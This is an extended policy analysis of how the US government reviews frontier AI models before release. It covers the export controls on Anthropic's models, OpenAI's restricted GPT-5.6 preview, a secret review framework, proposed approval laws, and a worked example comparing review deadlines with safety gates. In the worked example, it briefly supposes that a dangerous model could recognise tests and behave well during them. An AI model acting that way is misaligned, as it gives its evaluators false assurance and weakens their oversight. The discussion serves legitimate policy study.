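Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June but withheld Mythos 5, a more powerful model. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei to place both under export controls. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* reports that the letter covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, so the controls extended to Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

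American citizens could still have used the models, but Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice (Quartz, 2026) and no workable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials acted because another company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed. Anthropic says nobody told it why they wanted a pause, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Anthropic reviewed the technique and concluded that it amounted to asking the model to read a program's code and point out the flaws. Other public models could do this, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and defenders routinely ask for it.

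Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Alex Stamos, a security expert who wanted the ban lifted, gave Tech Policy Press a more mixed view. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, and especially good at writing working attacks, but not the unbeatable hacker that people imagined. He said Anthropic had partly brought the trouble on itself by playing up Mythos. The letter imposed the same controls on Mythos and on Fable, the only one of the two that the public could use, although Stamos pointed out that the models differed in significant ways.

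The legal basis was export-control law, not the executive order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic described the letter as an "export controls directive" that cited "national security authorities", and the government did not publish it. Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of the legal claim and the evidence.

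Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. He said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the chance that they would reach people who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that a licence was "no longer required" to export them. Two named AI models had needed a government licence for 18 days, starting less than two weeks after the president disclaimed any plan to create such a requirement.

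Lutnick also wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Neither "alignment" nor "diversion risks" gives another company a standard it could try to meet. Lutnick set out the withdrawal in a letter to Anthropic that Reuters saw. The models had faced a condition-based gate, but the public could not read its conditions when the gate closed or when it opened.

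A 30-day window might have revealed the jailbreak before millions of people had the model. But the agencies had until August to design the window, so Anthropic could not have entered it in June. Outsiders also keep finding jailbreaks after a model's release, so even a longer review would not remove the need for some power to act later.

### GPT-5.6: a request that OpenAI accepted

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber and science offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began the limited preview the next day.

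A source told Axios that the government stepped in this time because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Nobody cited a particular flaw. OpenAI and the administration both considered the model about as capable as Mythos 5, according to Quartz.

The government invoked no legal power, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But Anthropic had just declined a similar request and lost two products within hours. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

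According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. This was the closest thing to a condition for wide release. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had the go-ahead, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

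The White House rejected that account. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". This matches the order's text, but it is harder to reconcile with the fact that the commerce secretary wanted agencies to approve the model, or that the company kept to a release plan it openly disliked until the talks had finished.

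The number of organisations with early access is uncertain. OpenAI said it had shared the names of "a small group of trusted partners" with the government. In August, Michelle De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) put the number at roughly 100 but did not separate GPT-5.6's partners from those of other models, so the two descriptions may refer to different lists. Nobody has published the names or the criteria for choosing them.

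Anthropic and OpenAI originally chose which partners got their strongest models first. By mid-July, government officials were deciding who would get future models, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, which ChinaTechNews (2026) republished. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

### A seven-page framework

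The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process, and they finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff briefed invited companies on the finished process. The White House does not plan to publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share something widely just because it was unclassified.

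Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), it exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. That probably means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. People familiar with the framework thought companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

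The exemption for open models spares companies such as Nvidia from a review that might slow them down while they compete with Chinese open models. But nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, whereas a company can switch off a closed one within hours, as Anthropic did. If an American open model became a powerful hacking tool, a review before release would be the government's only good chance to stop it.

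GPT-6 Astra is the first model known to have gone through government review after the framework was finished. OpenAI had already slowed its release to add safety tests because the model might have reached the Critical threshold. Altman confirmed the government's review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called it a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying customers within days. It is not publicly known how long officials had the model or what they found.

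The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them.

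Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list the government had to give of the records it was withholding. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The only record the government pointed to for its legal authority is a draft executive order from 24 May that includes discussion of the matter with government lawyers. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared to use a model before release.

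The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, so officials were clearing partners by name five weeks before they finished the rules for this. The government said it withheld the names because they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Companies therefore seem to propose partners from among their customers, and officials choose from those.

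The government claims that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". It relies partly on an exemption for properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

### What happens on day 31

Other US agencies already use 30-day periods, and their rules show how much is missing from this one.

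| | First human trial of a drug | Merger | Covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 days start when | The FDA receives the application | Both companies have filed | The order has no rule |
| The company must wait | Yes | Yes | No |
| To get more time, the government can | Impose a clinical hold | Send a second request | Ask the company |
| If the government does nothing | The trial may begin | The deal may close | The company may release the model, as it could have before |

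The order counts its 30 days back from the date the company plans to give the model to partners, so the company controls the timing and can move the date. If a company gives officials a model on 1 September and retrains it on 20 September to write better code, it is unclear from the order's text whether officials have 30 days with the new version or 11. This is likely to come up, because AI companies often adjust models until shortly before launch. The FDA handles a similar problem with a rule under which a major amendment can add three months to a review.

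The period before the 30 days is also open-ended, because the NSA director must first determine whether the model is covered and the order sets no deadline for that. Officials had been discussing GPT-5.6 with OpenAI since before Anthropic's shutdown on 12 June, so they were involved for at least 27 days before the general release, although the formal restriction lasted 13 days. Merger reviews have a similar uncounted stage, during the talks before companies notify the European Commission.

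The order provides no grounds for an extension. If officials find a jailbreak on day 28 and want two more weeks, they can only ask. Merging companies often agree to such requests by signing timing agreements, but they know the agency would otherwise have to win in court. An AI company has to consider that the Commerce Department could restrict its model by letter, with 90 minutes' notice.

This threat also weakens the default when the 30 days expire. If officials have not responded by then, the company may release its model. But their silence does not count as clearance, and the Commerce Department could impose export controls the next day. Ramkumar reports that industry executives told the Wall Street Journal bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if a safety concern emerged afterwards. Although the legal default is release, a cautious company will probably wait until an official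 reassures it.

### Published limits or private discretion

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that the government should review frontier models before release, but argues that it needs a maximum period with release by default. OpenAI's proposal for a law also includes automatic release. If officials wanted to restrict a model for longer, they would have to name the law that lets them do so and state their reasons. De Mooy would have each review end in one of five outcomes:

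- release
- release with conditions
- limited release
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- a restriction under a named law

The company would receive a written explanation and could appeal to a different government authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

This would remove most of the uncertainty about day 31. But a default of release, like the deemed clearance of EU mergers, is safest when most products are harmless, and the NSA director would select covered models because they are dangerous in the wrong hands. If CAISI were short of staff, the most capable models would reach the public before anyone had finished testing them. De Mooy's option of a fixed delay reduces this risk if officials know by the deadline what evidence they still need.

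A closed model is easier to withdraw than a merger is to undo, so release by default is less dangerous than it first appears. But attackers may use the model before the company switches it off, and they could keep the stolen data and the flaws they had found.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that normally opposes licensing, has argued with good reason that secret discretion may be worse than open licensing. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the standard, compare its treatment with a rival's and ask a court to review a refusal. Under a secret process, it may not learn why officials are unhappy, as Anthropic says happened to it in June, and the public can't tell whether officials are treating companies alike. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Frazier and Rozenshtein quote, called government access through back channels "opaque and essentially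 lawless".

Critics on the left have reached a similar conclusion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a president could block one company's model and allow a model from a rival in which his family had invested, without anyone finding out. It does not claim that this has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The think tank wants Congress to give the executive temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

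Open licensing would also have drawbacks. NuScale spent more than $500 million applying for approval of its first reactor design, and a similarly expensive licensing system for AI would favour the three companies that can already afford it. A licensing law would also be harder to correct than an informal process. The Commerce Department reversed its decision on Anthropic's models in 18 days, whereas Congress took more than fifty years to put deadlines on environmental studies. Cato's comparison is therefore strongest for companies already under government review, because they bear the burden of a licence without its protections. Smaller developers, which mostly face no review now, might be worse off under licensing.

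The administration has given several reasons for keeping the process private and informal. It claims disclosure would harm national security, and the order protects companies' trade secrets during testing. The president also worried that a heavier process would slow American companies in their race with China. An informal process can change as quickly as the models do. Officials told CNBC and Axios that companies remain free to decide.

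Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Hackers could use a detailed description of the NSA's tests to learn which attacks it considers most dangerous. A public list of partners would show thieves where to look for the strongest unreleased models. A company that knew the exact threshold might also train a model to score just below it, much as Boeing understated MCAS in its documents to avoid extra scrutiny.

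These reasons don't justify keeping the timing rules secret, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing when the 30 days start or whether officials can extend them. As a precedent, De Mooy points to US export rules, which for decades published the length of encryption key that required a licence while the government's methods for judging encryption stayed classified. De Mooy suggests a similar public screen for AI, such as the amount of computing used in training, although a developer can also design around that. Officials would then use classified tests for the final judgment.

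The secrecy affects some companies more than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw the draft and could comment on it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), companies not invited to the August meeting had to guess what the framework says. A start-up training its first powerful model may have to ask the government whether the framework applies to it before it can find out what the framework requires.

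## Competing proposals for an AI approval law

The 30-day window has no rule for what happens after it ends. Since June 2026, AI companies, advocates and members of Congress have proposed laws that would supply one. The proposals differ most on who should bear the burden when a model is ready for release before its evaluation is finished.

On 2 June, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models by a fixed deadline. On 10 June Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which lists several ways an agency could act against unsafe models. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed permanent government examiners and short emergency orders in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a compulsory wait before a much stronger model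 helps build its successor.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | ARI | Amodei's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A deadline for CAISI, of unstated length | None | 72 hours for an emergency order | 60 to 90 days for the developer |
| If time runs short or runs out | The developer may release the model | Too little time for the evaluator counts as a violation | The order lapses | The developer may use the model to build the next one |
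| Who can get more time | Nobody | Not applicable | The government, by going to court | An agency could lengthen the wait |
| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The government, subject to a court | Nobody, under this rule |

### OpenAI's deadline for the evaluator

OpenAI's proposed requirement would start only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. Developers would then submit their most capable models before public release, and CAISI would examine what each model can do and how well its safeguards work. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block the release, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also publish the findings and explain its response.

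OpenAI wants Congress to set the deadline but doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed it because of staffing, hardware or "other constraints", the developer could release the model "without penalty". This is a ceiling clock, and as in an American merger review, the applicant could go ahead when it expired. Unlike the merger agencies, though, CAISI would have no power to go to court before then.

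The blueprint doesn't specify when the clock starts, or whether it stops if the developer hands over the model late or answers questions slowly. "Other constraints" could cover a delay that the developer caused. Merger law avoids this problem by starting the second 30 days only after the companies have answered the government's questions, and an AI law could do the same.

OpenAI also wants federal agencies to keep frontier models off government systems until the models have been through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that released an unevaluated model might still have to wait to sell it to those agencies.

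### The dispute over automatic release

Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line. Khan's main criticism is that the rule binds developers least when CAISI is overloaded. Suppose the law allows 60 days, CAISI has two teams, and each evaluation takes a team 30 days. CAISI can then evaluate four models in that time. If five companies each submit a model on the same day, the fifth model reaches the public without an evaluation.

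Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. A 30-day extension would let CAISI finish the fifth model, and the company would know that its wait ended on day 90. But an extension only helps with a temporary rush. If five models arrived every 60 days, the backlog would grow by one each time, and any fixed extension would soon be too short to clear it. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts who can earn more in industry.

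A good argument for OpenAI's rule is that no single official can hold up a release by doing nothing. An agency that can block a product by staying silent never has to give a reason, and the company has no decision to appeal. Courts seldom help applicants who sue over delay alone. Khan accepts that avoiding a "single government censor" is a legitimate aim. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, also argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that slow or undefined reviews keep strong models from the people who defend computer systems. Lehane wrote this in July, days after OpenAI finished negotiating the release of GPT-5.6.

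A limited extension would preserve most of this protection, because an official still couldn't delay the model past a known date. The two sides are therefore only a few weeks apart on the deadline, but they disagree much more about what should happen after an evaluation is finished. Suppose CAISI reports on day 40 that a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model on day 41, provided it published the finding and its response. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* found it unclear what should happen if tests show that a model is too dangerous to release.

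Khan points out that the developer would still face pressure from bad publicity and liability for severe harm, but that neither can reverse a catastrophe. A longer deadline would therefore add little safety unless CAISI's conclusions also had some legal force.

The default may also affect who lobbies for CAISI's budget. Drug companies pay for FDA reviewers because a drug can't go on sale until the agency decides. OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI and let it hire quickly, but under automatic release an AI company could launch on time even if Congress ignored the request.

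### Anthropic's four violations

Anthropic published its framework with an essay in which Amodei argued that Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a safety report with each significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the strongest models and publish its own review.

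Under one option, a government agency could act in four situations:

1. The required reports or evaluations are missing.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or block further model releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

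The third violation makes the developer, rather than the public, bear the consequences of a hurried evaluation. A company that gave testers three days would risk a penalty, so it would have reason to hand over the model early. But Anthropic doesn't define how much time is enough. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report each took more than two months, and few companies would hold back a model that long unless they had to. The framework also doesn't distinguish between a developer that delivered late and an evaluator that worked slowly, so a slow evaluator could put a company in breach.

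Despite these powers, the framework doesn't clearly require a developer to wait for the evaluator's review before each release. The evaluator reviews the most recent risk report, which could be months old, and the ban applies to "further" models. A company could therefore release a dangerous model and lose permission to release only the next one. The power to restrict a model already in use is closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft than to type certification.

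Anthropic also offers lawmakers ways to limit the agency. One would let it act only on the four violations, not on its own view of the risk. Another would require it to sue for every remedy, except that it could impose temporary measures against imminent dangers, which would expire after a set period unless a court upheld them. An agency under both limits would resemble the American merger authorities, but without the waiting period that gives them time to go to court.

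In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This was at the narrow end of the range Anthropic had offered in June, when too little testing time could have been enough to block a model. The draft also would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

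### Standing examiners and 72-hour orders

ARI's plan has no review clock for each model because examiners would supervise developers continuously. ARI borrows this idea from the Federal Reserve, whose staff supervise the largest American banks in the same way. A regulator would set minimum safety standards and update them on a fixed cycle. Examiners would check whether each developer's safety framework meets the standards and whether the developer follows that framework. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

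Examiners who already knew a company's systems would need less time to understand a new model, and they could start before the company had chosen a launch date. But continuous examination requires many people, and ARI expects that the government probably couldn't keep it up for every developer as the field grows. Once there were enough qualified private verifiers, they would share the work. In the last phase, two of them would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

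ARI would also require every developer to state in its framework the conditions under which it would stop. A developer would halt further development or release during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. OpenAI's worry about silent officials applies most to this condition-based gate, because an examiner could raise a doubt and never settle it unless the law limited how long a dispute could last.

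For dangers that the standards hadn't foreseen, a few senior officials could order a developer to stop work on a model or withdraw it. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the judges hadn't ruled within a fixed period. To win an extension, the government would need substantial evidence that severe harm was already happening or imminent.

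Under ARI's rule, an order lapses if the official who issued it misses the deadline. The government would have had to take its case for the June controls on Anthropic's models to a judge by the third day. That is very little time to analyse a jailbreak. Officials could have filed before finishing their analysis, but they might have filed a weak case to keep the order in force.

The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, much as the FDA's fee programme does every five.

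### A wait before AI helps build its successor

Amodei's November essay also includes gates. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training, and developers could not train or release more capable models without matching gains in safety and security. The waiting period is a separate rule for AI that speeds up its own improvement.

A proposal quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) would bar a developer, for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

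This is a floor clock meant to slow a cycle in which a stronger model speeds up research, which produces another strong model sooner. The merger waiting period, by contrast, is meant to give officials time to object. Amodei had argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The model faces no test on the last day, and nobody has to make a finding or finish an evaluation, so a shortage of evaluators can't cut the wait short.

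Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which starts after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security researchers may use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the pressure that competition and investors put on AI companies. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen it.

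The company also delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment and was not responding to any incident. He also reported that staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

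Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay therefore combines a minimum wait with a condition, although Anthropic alone judges whether it has met the condition.

### How much time the wait would buy

A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because the company can keep working with its previous model. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the staff's 60 days of work with the old model would have taken 30 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 30 days. If the new model would make research 25% faster, the delay is 12 days.

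Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new frontier model delays superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's proposed 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would not provide that much time. Their exact figures depend on a forecast of unobserved events, but the reason for the shortfall is sound.

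Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, uses a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude remain before the company loses control, and all progress stops during each wait, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Under the same generous assumptions, 60-day waits would add nearly a year. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than its initial length.

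Such a rule would be hard to define. Companies often keep adjusting a model after its main training, so they could argue about when the wait begins. A developer could also make several small improvements, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. The exemption for safety research could also be a gap, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. Inspectors would need to see which model the staff were using and for what. Amodei separately proposes placing evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees.

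### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Neither of the main House proposals requires a model to pass a review before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. It would have required developers to publish a report on each new model's risks by the time of release. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatened death or serious injury, according to a summary from Trahan's office.

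In July the two introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. It adds outside checks on the largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each developer would hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety continuously. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Under the bill, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage.

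The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a clock for each stage.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 10 April | The Secretary must decide, if the company asked on the last day |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
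| 9 July | A final order issued on 10 April lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A company that asked for a hearing sooner would get an earlier decision, and the provisional order would lapse a week after that decision unless a final order followed. The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. If officials did nothing, the model could therefore return, as under ARI's plan.

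The bill gives a company much less recourse to the courts than ARI would. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, so a company could lose its model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but could choose the hearing officer.

The bill would end informal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model for that reason. But the bill might not have stopped the June action against Anthropic, which the Commerce Department later attributed to the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. A future secretary could again use export law by citing a reason other than imminent catastrophe.

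### Capture and favouritism

Critics of a blocking power fear that it would protect the companies already at the top. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), a conservative commentary, questions who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposes. Khan makes a more specific criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the top tier. The burden on start-ups would depend on the size threshold and on who pays for the audits and evaluations.

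ARI would cover a developer that trained a model with 10²⁶ calculations and spent $100 million on training in a year. Anthropic's proposal sets a computing threshold ten times lower, but would exempt a company with little revenue until its research spending passed $1 billion. It would therefore exempt some well-funded start-ups that ARI would cover, even though their models could be as dangerous as a large company's.

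Companies could also gain influence over the tests. Khan notes that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures and would have to hire people from them. Researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, so whoever designs those tests would largely decide what counts as dangerous. Company influence would be a problem even if CAISI could only advise, but it would be more serious if a failed test kept a rival's product off the market. Anthropic expects companies to seek out lenient evaluators and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

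An approval law also creates a risk of political favouritism. Anthropic proposed that an agency hold equally capable models to the same standard and ignore anything unrelated to their risks, and that courts review its decisions quickly. Anthropic published that clause two days before the Commerce Department put the company's models under export controls. The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. It would require the Secretary to give written reasons for a final order, publish the order with any necessary redactions, and notify Congress within three days.

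Disclosure would help a company that suspected unfair treatment, but it covers only orders the Secretary issues. If the Secretary ignored a verifier's warning about a favoured company, there would be no order to publish. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and may overrule them.

Rejecting a blocking power wouldn't remove the danger of favouritism, because the government has already restricted models without a law written for the purpose. The favouritism objection is strongest against a power with vague conditions. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is narrower than "diversion risks", but it still leaves much to an official's judgement.

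### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act hasn't become law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, and it was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

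The elections may improve the prospects for a stricter law. Parekh describes a "blue wave" for the Democrats, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI development. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, so a version of it could return under either party. But Terry (2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

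Whether federal law should override state law will be one of the hardest points to settle. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would override much of the recent legislation in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI also wants a single national standard. Amodei argues that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

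Khan worries that if Congress overrides the state laws before the federal system works, neither will protect anyone in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write its main rules. If those rules were as late as the average in Gersen and O'Connell's data on federal deadlines, they would arrive about a year and a half after the act became law.

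## Which design fits frontier AI evaluation

Lawmakers could copy several timing rules from the eight cases so far. In the table, the reactor row covers only the NRC's final finding that a plant may operate. The last row follows OpenAI's plan because the proposed AI laws differ so much and its deadline is the most explicit.

| Case | What starts the clock | Ceiling or floor | If time runs out | Ways to extend | Main failure under time pressure | Main form of gaming |
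|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | The application, after a 60-day filing check if the ingredient is new | Ceiling | The drug stays off the market | One three-month extension per round | Approvals bunch before the target date, perhaps with more safety problems | Sending major new data late |
| Environmental statements | A step by the agency, such as a notice of intent | Ceiling | The project stays blocked, but the applicant can sue | The agency sets a new date | Thin studies | Doing the work before the official start |
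| US mergers | Both filings, then both answers to a second request | Floor for the companies, in effect a ceiling for the agency | The deal may close | Refiling, a second request or a timing agreement | Agencies investigate a smaller share of deals during a surge | Offering concessions late |
| Reactor operation | No clock | Neither | The reactor stays off | Not needed | Costly delay over incomplete records | Asking to amend the criteria |
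| Aircraft | No clock | Neither | The aircraft stays uncertified | Not needed | The maker's own schedule affects what it tells the reviewer | Making a change look small |
| AI companies' policies | No clock, apart from Anthropic's 14-day internal wait | Neither | The company decides | The company decides | Tests squeezed in before a launch date | Rewriting the conditions |
| US 30-day window | The planned release to partners, counting backwards | Neither | The company may release the model | Officials can only ask | Unfinished tests, or a sudden restriction by letter | Changing the model or the date |
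| OpenAI's proposed law | Not stated | Ceiling | The developer may release the model | None | Models reach the public unevaluated | Handing the model over late |

The last two entries on gaming are predictions, because nobody has yet caught a company doing either.

People game a clock mostly at its start, during its pauses and in its final weeks. An agency can start an environmental study before announcing it, the European Commission can suspend a merger review repeatedly, and merging companies can offer concessions at the last minute. People try to influence a gate through the wording of its conditions and the choice of evidence. Boeing played down MCAS, and Anthropic, perhaps for good reasons, redefined its research threshold.

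The comparison probably makes clocks look worse than they are. Approval dates are public, so researchers could measure how drug approvals bunch before a deadline. Softening a condition leaves no similar public record. For example, investigators looked into Boeing's internal notes only after two crashes.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how a clock and a gate respond to a shortage of testers. They are not estimates for any real model.

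Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that testers find the danger in a dangerous model at a steady rate of 5% a day. The chance that they have still missed it after t days is e^(−0.05t), which is about 22% after 30 days. If they have found nothing by then, the remaining risk is the chance that the model is dangerous and they missed it, divided by the chance that they would find nothing:

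risk = 0.1 × e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.1 × e^(−0.05t) + 0.9)

The remaining risk is 2.4% after 30 clean days and 0.12% after 90. A 30-day clock that ends in release gives the public the model while the risk is still 2.4%, whereas a gate that requires a risk of 1% or less delays release until day 48.

If a rival submits a model in the same week and the testers divide their time equally between the two, they find dangers at half the rate. The 30-day clock then releases each model with a 5.0% risk that it is dangerous, while the gate still waits for the risk to fall to 1%, which takes until day 96. Out of 100 such models, 10 of them dangerous, the clock would release about five of the dangerous ones and the gate about one, but the gate would release the 90 safe ones 66 days later than the clock.

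The gate's advantage depends on tests that can detect the danger. Suppose one dangerous model in five can't be caught, perhaps because it recognises tests and behaves well in them. Two models in every hundred are then dangerous but pass however long the testing lasts, so the risk at full strength never falls below 2.2%. The gate never opens unless someone loosens the standard or finds another kind of evidence.

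That assumes the officials know about the blind spot. If they don't, they will open the gate on day 48, believing the risk is 1% when it is 2.9%.

### When to stop testing

Before his studies of FDA deadlines, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter had treated approval as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator who keeps revising an estimate of how dangerous a drug is as trial results arrive. Patients and companies press for approval, and the model penalizes delay. It treats approval as irreversible because even a recall would not repair the regulator's reputation.

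Such a regulator should not approve the drug as soon as the benefits seem to exceed the danger, because more evidence might change the answer. In Carpenter's notation, the regulator approves when the estimated danger falls to

δA − (S² ÷ 2σ²) × F″

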